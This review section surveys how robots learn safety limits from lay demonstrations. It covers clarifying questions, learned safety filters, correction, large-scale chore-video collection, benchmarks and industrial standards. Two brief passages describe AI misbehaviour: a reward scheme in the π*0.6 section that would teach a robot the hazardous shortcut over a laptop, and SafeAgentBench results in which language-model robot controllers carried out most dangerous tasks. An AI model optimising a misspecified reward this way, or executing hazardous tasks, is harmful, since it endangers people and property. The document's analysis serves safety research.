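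### Was it the question or the weighting?

These figures compare weighted demonstrations from the third condition with unweighted ones from the other two. When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting from the third condition, its result fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When they weighted all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (every p-value was at least 0.183), although the trend still favoured naming the feature.

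Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named a feature, because otherwise it has no information about what the person was attending to. This is a good defence of the method as a whole, but the study doesn't show that the question produced more informative demonstrations. A robot that had correctly identified the neglected feature might have done nearly as well by changing the weights without telling anyone why. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

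The robot's question affected what people did, though not always as intended. On average, they kept almost the same distance from the laptop whether or not the robot had asked about it. But some took the question as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others moved as far away as they could. The spread in distance between participants more than doubled for the laptop and more than quadrupled for a person.

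People also became less consistent about whatever the robot had not asked about. When it asked about distance to a person, the spread in their demonstrated distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as wide as with no guidance. ASQ's weighting allows for this, but a policy that simply copied the new demonstrations could become less careful around laptops as it became more careful around people.

Watching the robot was a poor substitute for an explanation. Participants often misidentified which feature the robot had got wrong, even though they had just heard all the objectives. Still, they didn't clearly prefer explanations. Five liked explanations best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Reported workload hardly differed.

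The participants knew all the objectives, so the study tested whether a question works as a reminder. A question could also alert people to something new, since anyone who hears that the robot is uncertain about the distance from its elbow to the shelf will probably look at the shelf. But the robot can ask about that distance only if it is already on the robot's list of features.

The researchers supplied that list. In one simulation, they added four irrelevant objects and had a language model, GPT-5.2, decide which features mattered. They instructed it to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject it if in doubt. This avoids asking people about irrelevant objects such as forks, but it might also remove a shelf that the elbow hits once in 1,000 trips. They also stated in the prompt that the cup was fragile and that a person was next to the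 table. Demonstrations can't add a new feature to ASQ's list, so a warning about an unknown hazard has to come from the researchers or the language model.

### Asking for a particular route

A robot can also ask for a demonstration between two particular places. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses such requests to find the boundary of a forbidden region. Its algorithm looks for points where earlier demonstrations pressed against the unknown boundary. It fits these points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates where the boundary lies and how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then generates several possible boundaries that fit the data and finds the most uncertain point on each. For each of these points, it chooses a start and a goal between which the best route would probably touch the boundary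 there.

If the robot had already learned how closely it could pass the left side of a laptop, for instance, it might request a demonstration around the right side. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. The method learned the limits more accurately than one that chose starts and goals at random.

As set up, this method does not require a lay operator to supply demonstrations. It models each demonstration as a solution to an optimisation problem that includes the true limit, so the demonstrator is assumed to know about every hazard and never cross the limit. Requesting a demonstration along a new route could help a person who knows about a hazard but hasn't had a reason to go near it, because they could then show where the limit is.

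The request could make matters worse if the person doesn't know about the hazard. If they let the elbow sweep over the shelf, the algorithm will count the space it had been most uncertain about as safe. The person might notice the shelf on the way, but the method doesn't depend on that and can't check whether they did.

### A safety filter learned from users

The methods described earlier for inferring limits use only safe demonstrations. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, in which people also demonstrate what they consider nearly dangerous. SECURE uses these examples to train a filter that checks actions before the robot carries them out.

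The filter is a *control barrier function*, written $h$, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The robot may take an action only if

$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition limits how fast the robot can approach danger. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a laptop minus 10 centimetres, and $\alpha(h)=2h$. The robot may approach at up to 40 centimetres a second when it is 30 centimetres away, at up to 10 when it is 15 centimetres away, and not at all at 10 centimetres.

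Engineers usually write $h$ by hand. SECURE instead trains a neural network to give positive values to states from the task demonstrations and negative values to states from the nearly dangerous demonstrations. While the robot is working, the filter samples many actions from its policy, discards those that break the condition, and averages the rest. If the average breaks the condition, the filter uses the nearest permitted action instead. The filter needs a model of how the robot moves to predict where an action will lead.

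Yang and colleagues tested SECURE on a real arm that cut tofu close to a person's arm. They provided the demonstrations themselves, along with 450 examples of their arms being too close. They compared it with behaviour cloning and with an IRL method, giving each method ten runs:

| Method | Runs that completed the task | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 | 10 |
| IRL without the filter | 8 | 10 |
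| SECURE | 9 | 0 |

Most runs of the two other methods counted as successful even though every one was dangerous. SECURE did much better, with ten safe runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of dangerous runs as high as 26 per cent. The comparison also doesn't show that a barrier function was necessary. SECURE had examples of dangerous arm positions, which the other methods didn't use, and another way of using those examples might have worked too.

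Twelve people without a robotics background then taught the arm to serve coffee, each demonstrating the task five times. The researchers replayed the movements, paused the robot at four points, and asked the person to move their own arm to positions they considered safe or unsafe. The person also tilted the cup to safe and unsafe angles. This took less than an hour and yielded 2,500 safe and 2,500 nearly dangerous states per participant.

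In a second session, participants fetched a book while the robot placed the coffee. Their average safety ratings ranged from 31 to 35 out of 42, depending on whether the policy and filter had learned from their own data or everyone's. Ratings were highest for a policy trained on everyone's data with a filter trained on the person's own. One participant said a personal filter matched their comfort zone exactly. Another felt that a robot with the shared filter was aiming the cup at their face. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, and Yang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

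Nobody used the robot without a filter in this study, so the ratings don't show how much the filter helped. The researchers also report how safe people thought the robot was, not how often it came too close or spilled coffee. A person's comfort zone may be a poor guide to real danger if they don't know how quickly the arm can stop.

SECURE works for hazards that people recognise but don't show while carrying out the task. It lets them show separately how close is too close, without having to balance this against keeping the cup upright. However, the researchers had already chosen arm distance and cup tilt as the relevant hazards, and participants only showed where the limits were. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that SECURE treats every state in the task demonstrations as safe, so the filter will permit any hazardous movement that someone makes unknowingly while teaching the task.

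The filter also depends on people giving enough examples of danger. In the harder of two simulated tasks, it became too permissive when safe examples outnumbered dangerous ones by more than four to one. Yang and colleagues report that it still performed well when half of the labels were wrong. This is hard to accept as evidence of robustness, because labels with only two possible values carry no information when half of them are wrong.

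### Safety knowledge from simulation

Information about danger can also come from a source other than the demonstrator. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a robot learns a household task from a single video of a person doing it. The robot divides the video into steps and tries movements similar to the person's until it finds some that suit its own body. Before each movement, it uses several neural networks trained in simulation to predict whether the movement is likely to be unsafe. If no safe movement would make progress, the robot goes back and tries another way.

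This can protect against a hazard that the person in the video has never considered. They don't need to know how far the robot's elbow sticks out, because the networks have learned what happens to the robot's body, not the person's. It also makes sense to take the goal from the video and learn from simulation which movements tend to go wrong.

But the developers have to decide what counts as going wrong and include it in the simulation. Networks that have learned to predict collisions won't account for the fact that hot coffee burns, or that one bowl on the table is an heirloom. The simulation also has to resemble the real world. Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between simulated and real violation rates, which suggests that this is difficult, although they tested different policies and tasks.

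### Correcting the robot while it works

A person can supervise the robot and take over when it makes a mistake, instead of anticipating every situation. Each correction becomes a new demonstration, recorded in a state the robot reached. This helps with the compounding errors of behaviour cloning.

In *RaC* (2025), when a robot was about to fail, a human operator steered it back to a familiar state and then showed it how to continue. The robots learned to hang up a shirt, seal a container and pack a takeaway box, and they outperformed the best earlier method with about a tenth of the data-collection time. These results concern task success, and learning to recover from a slipped grasp doesn't necessarily teach a robot to avoid hazards such as a hot pan.

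Corrections can help when someone knows about a hazard but didn't demonstrate how to avoid it. The person may have forgotten about the laptop while guiding the arm, but they will probably remember it when the cup heads towards the keyboard. They may still react too late. An arm moving at 60 centimetres a second travels 30 centimetres in the half second that someone might need to react, and it then has to brake, so the cup may already be above the laptop when the arm stops.

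Physical corrections can also be ambiguous. Merker and colleagues point out that people may change more than they mean to when they correct a robot. Somebody who pushes the arm away from the laptop may also tilt the cup, and the robot has to work out which change they wanted. The driving software tested by Schwager and colleagues had a similar problem when it learned from accidental pedal presses.

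Supervising the robot might reveal some hazards that the person overlooked while teaching it. With both hands free, they can watch the whole arm instead of just the cup, and may see the elbow approach the shelf. But people who watched Merker and colleagues' robot often misidentified its mistake. The workers who taught Sena and Howard's robot also benefited little from choosing their own tests.

A supervisor who doesn't recognise a hazard won't intervene. An algorithm that treats the lack of a correction as approval will raise its estimate of the probability that the movement is safe each time the robot's elbow passes over a shelf and nothing falls.

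## What large-scale data collection and deployed robots show

The best argument for lay demonstrations may be that there can be so many of them, which experiments with a few dozen volunteers don't show. Micro1, a data company in California, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries who film themselves doing chores and send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang's April 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. A month earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* gave a figure of 1,000 people in 60 countries, so either the workforce is growing quickly or the two counts include different groups of people. Micro1 now receives more than 40 times as much video each month as there is in all of *Ego4D*, a research collection from 2021 that contains 3,670 hours from 931 people.

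### Who films and who steers

First-person video, which the industry calls egocentric data, is cheaper to collect than demonstrations in which people steer robots, because it requires only a camera and wages of about $5 to $20 an hour, while steering requires buying the robots. Instawork, an agency for temporary workers, handed out headbands with phone mounts at a café in Los Angeles and paid $80 for two hours of chores. Rest of World reports that the Chinese online retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. Shift, which belongs to a German start-up, pays more than 35,000 people in 15 countries, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Business Insider article.

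Many of these people know their task very well. One of Shift's contributors repairs old aircraft engines in his garage in Turkey. The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’* describes a textile technician whose camera recorded how he eased his grip to free a jammed machine without damaging the thread. They are lay operators only in that they have no training in robotics. None of these reports mentions testing recruits' knowledge of hazards.

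Some workers don't know that they are demonstrating. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in an Indian textile factory who had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for. Managers had told a technician only that the recordings would "improve operations". Workers who don't know about the robot can't be teaching it on purpose, so a robot that assumes they are would misread them in the way Milli and Dragan's theorem describes.

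Remote steering continues alongside the filming, above all in China, which has announced at least 60 robot training centres. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes one where hundreds of young people work in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons. At another, planned for Fujian province, operators will guide robots through thousands of repetitions of actions such as stacking cups and wiping tables, according to China Daily (2026). Many companies hire these operators through outsourcing firms, and Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* notes that the job has a low barrier to entry. Operators who repeat such actions all day will become good at steering the robot and should make fewer handling errors than the novices in one-hour experiments, but they get no comparable practice at noticing hazards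 in other people's kitchens.

### What the instructions ask for

In its *Participant Guide*, the company Workstream requires people who film at home to record 12 to 15 hours a week, keep their arms in view for more than 90 per cent of the time, and work in good light. The guide bans heights, fire, power tools, hazardous materials and anything that could endanger the participant or others. Its 64 sample actions include picking up fragile items carefully and avoiding obstacles while reaching.

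The bans protect the person with the camera. They don't tell anyone how to do a permitted task safely, for instance where to put a knife down or how far to keep a hot drink from a laptop. Nor does the guide's list of unusable footage include careless technique. Some of its rules could even remove precautions from the recordings:

| Rule | Precaution it could remove |
|---|---|
| Long pauses and waiting make footage unusable | Waiting for a pan to cool or for somebody to pass |
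| Stop and record again after an interruption | Putting down a knife because a child has come in |
| Avoid unnecessary head movement | Looking round before turning with a hot pot |
| No fire, heights or hazardous materials | Handling a gas flame, a stepladder or bleach correctly |

Workstream has good reasons for these rules. Nobody should pay people to take risks for a camera, and footage of hours of waiting would be useless for teaching hand movements. But a robot trained on the footage would get far fewer examples of precautions than someone who lived in the same home.

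Other companies check for similar things. Shaip's *Advancing Embodied AI with Real-World Egocentric Video Data*, a supplier's account of its own work, describes reviewers who look for idle footage and missing consent and give reasons when they reject a clip. *AoE* (Yang, 2026) describes a phone app that starts recording when it detects hand movement and screens clips by length. The founder of Objectways, an American company that collects recordings in India and elsewhere, told CNN that only about half of the footage people submit is usable. He didn't say how much of the rest, if any, was unsafe.

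Rejections also change what people film next. Reviewers turned down a cooking video from a couple in Pasadena because steam had blocked the view, and the couple have since avoided steamy dishes to make sure they get paid. As a result, their recordings now show less steam, which can scald people.

After the review, annotators label the video frame by frame. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* lists labels for hand poses, grasp points, the timing of contact and the name of each action. These labels describe what the person did. A label such as "carry cup" would be equally correct whether the person carried the cup around the laptop or over it.

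Sunain, a start-up that ships wrist cameras to its contributors, encourages them to behave naturally and switch between tasks. Its chief executive gives the example of someone who hears a tap running, stops cooking to turn it off, and then goes back to the stove. Such recordings include precautions that a rule against interruptions would exclude.

### The argument from scale

Robot developers hope that large amounts of data will make robots capable, as large amounts of text did for language models. They argue that this will also help with safety, because people in thousands of homes will encounter more situations than any laboratory could set up, everyone else's good examples will outweigh one person's mistakes, and a model with broad knowledge will have enough common sense to handle whatever the demonstrations miss.

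The point about variety is strong, because a hazard that arises once in 10,000 hours would probably never appear in a user study but would occur about 16 times a month at Micro1's rate of collection. Objectways collects data in several countries because kitchens and even brooms differ between them. Business Insider reports that unusual recordings, such as the engine repairs, help models cope with unfamiliar situations.

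Large datasets aren't always varied, though. One Objectways employee said his team would record people unscrewing bottle caps about 100 times, and the company films some chores in a mock three-bedroom house. A woman in Shandong who films herself for six hours a day told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless because she cleans it every day. Her recordings therefore contain less and less of the clutter that a household robot would have to deal with. Digital Divide Data, another supplier, cites a study by a research consortium in which variety that matched the robot's tasks improved learning, while raw volume did not explain the gains.

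More data also can't supply examples that the collection rules exclude. If everyone stops filming when a child walks in, the data won't show the right reaction, however many hours are collected.

Nobody knows how much data would be enough. Micro1's head of robotics data thinks robots need billions of hours. At 160,000 hours a month, his company would take about 520 years to collect one billion. An executive at Encord, which prepares data for robot companies, estimates that a home robot would need five times the content of YouTube. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the bet on scale is "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

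Random errors average out across many demonstrations, but shared ones don't, and large-scale collection creates new shared errors because thousands of people follow the same filming rules. Averaging can also mix in behaviour that is safe in one place but unsafe in another. An Objectways employee explained that a robot can grip the steel plates used in many Indian households hard without damaging them, but the same grip would shatter a ceramic plate in an American kitchen. A good model could learn to tell the plates apart, but ordinary video doesn't record how hard people grip, so Mecka AI, which began with a filming app, is developing gloves that measure it.

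### What the developers' own models learn from

A *robot foundation model* is a large neural network trained on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot, which developers then adapt to particular jobs. Most current ones are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They are usually built from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, which is meant to give them common sense.

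Training on video of people doing chores seems to improve robots' performance. Nvidia reported in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training raised its success rate by more than 50 per cent on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe. The success rate doesn't measure how safely the robot handled the syringe while completing the task.

*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. The result supports the argument from scale when it comes to completing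 tasks, since variety in one kind of data helped the robot in new places.

The company's later paper, *π\*0.6* (2025), suggests that robots trained on demonstrations alone can still improve a lot. Its robots first learned from demonstrations, then practised on their own, with expert operators taking over to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, this second stage more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved failures.

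The improvement depends on what the company counts as good. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step and many more if the attempt fails, and a second network learns to predict the score from any situation. The robot then favours actions that turned out better than predicted. Suppose it can carry a cup over a laptop in 40 steps or around it in 50. If both trips count as successes, the route over the laptop scores −40 and the route around it −50, so practice will teach the robot to go over the laptop. To prevent this, somebody has to notice the hazard and label that route as a failure.

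### Testing models for safety

General knowledge might supply what the demonstrators left out. Training on text about burns and short circuits could teach a model that coffee should be kept away from laptops, even if nobody in its training videos kept them apart.

Researchers have tested this kind of knowledge mainly with questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests built partly from robot camera images and hospital injury reports. The tests check whether a model's judgements about what a robot should do match people's. The best result was 84.3 per cent agreement, from a model using a *constitution*, a list of written rules that another model had drafted, and agreement was lower without one.

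A language model may recognise that a task is dangerous and still carry it out. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models controlling a simulated household robot on 750 tasks, many of them hazardous. Even the most cautious system refused only 10 per cent of the dangerous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the figure may be out of date.

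Neither test can show much about demonstrations, because the models were choosing or judging actions described in words and had learned to do so mostly from text and images. The ManiGuard experiments by Peng and colleagues are more relevant because they measured movement. Their robots broke safety rules that none of the demonstrations used for fine-tuning had broken, so unsafe demonstrations in that data set can't be the cause. Possible causes include the models' earlier training, situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and small errors in copying. In the experiments by Balaji and colleagues, however, removing recordings in which something was damaged made a real robot much safer, which suggests that the demonstrations were a cause of its unsafe behaviour.

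A model could also pass the written tests, correctly answering that coffee ruins laptops, and still spill a full cup by turning the robot too fast. Rutav Shah, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that robots lack the intuition for force, friction and uncertainty that people acquire over a lifetime.

### Robots already at work

Data from deployed robots should show how much of this matters, but companies publish little about accidents and near misses, and calculating an accident rate also requires the number of hours the robots worked. Most public data covers task completion. Alexander Verl, chairman of research at the International Federation of Robotics, told CNN that humanoid robots in controlled settings such as factories complete their tasks 99.9 per cent of the time, while robots fold T-shirts successfully about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

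That difference can't be credited to the training data, because a factory robot has a simpler job and surroundings arranged for it. Comparing a new model with an older one raises the same problem, because companies often change the data, the network and the robot's hands at the same time. To find out what the demonstrations contributed, a company would have to vary only who gave them.

People often stay close to robots in homes, too. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, sent a humanoid to a flat in Beijing, where it took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing. A housekeeper came with it and did most of the chores. If nothing went wrong on such a visit, the reason might be the robot's training, its slowness or the housekeeper. The founder of Objectways worries that a robot tidying a playroom might not be able to tell a doll from a baby. He said tests with babies are a long way off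 but tests with dogs have begun.

### Where the limits come from

Engineers set the safety limits of industrial robots through a *risk assessment*, not from demonstrations. They list what could hurt someone, estimate how badly and how often, and choose measures to reduce the risk. They may put up a fence, cap the arm's speed and force, or add sensors that trigger a *protective stop* when somebody comes too close. The main international standard for this work is ISO 10218. Its current edition, from 2025, includes most of the content of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

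One method in these documents calculates how far from a person the robot must be when it starts to stop:

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $t_s$ is the robot's stopping time, and $d_s$ is the distance the robot travels while braking. $C$ allows for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres a second.

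The arm in the earlier braking example moves at 60 centimetres a second and stops within 6 centimetres, in 0.2 seconds. If it reacts in a tenth of a second, it needs 48 + 6 + 6 = 60 centimetres, before adding $C$ and $Z$. With a full cup of coffee, it has to brake more gently and takes one second to stop, so the distance grows to more than 2 metres, most of which the person covers while the robot slows down. A recording of someone carrying coffee contains none of these numbers, and the demonstrator would have no reason to guess that the robot needs 2 metres.

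If contact with a person is allowed, ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum force for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons when the robot presses on a hand and 65 on a face. Its pressure limits come from an experiment that measured when pressure starts to hurt. A controller can enforce limits on speed, force and distance no matter which program chose the movement, so the limits still work if a learned policy behaves unexpectedly.

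However, they don't cover everything a household needs. An arm can pour coffee on a laptop without exceeding any force limit. Stopping isn't always safe, either. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American pointed out that a humanoid falls over if it loses power, and for that reason preferred robots with arms on a wheeled base. ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, partly addresses the wider problem by including wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards a manufacturer has to deal with. The manufacturer still has to work out which decisions would be wrong in a particular kitchen.

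European law addresses learned behaviour more explicitly. The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in the way the manufacturer intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer therefore has to define that space, whatever the robot has learned from its demonstrators.

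The strictest rule applies when machine learning itself performs a safety function. If a company relied on a learned filter such as SECURE to keep a robot away from people, and the filter counted as "self-evolving", an independent body would have to assess it before the robot went on sale. Lawyers may disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If a learned policy only decided how to carry the cup, and a conventional controller enforced the limits, the policy would not by itself make this assessment necessary.
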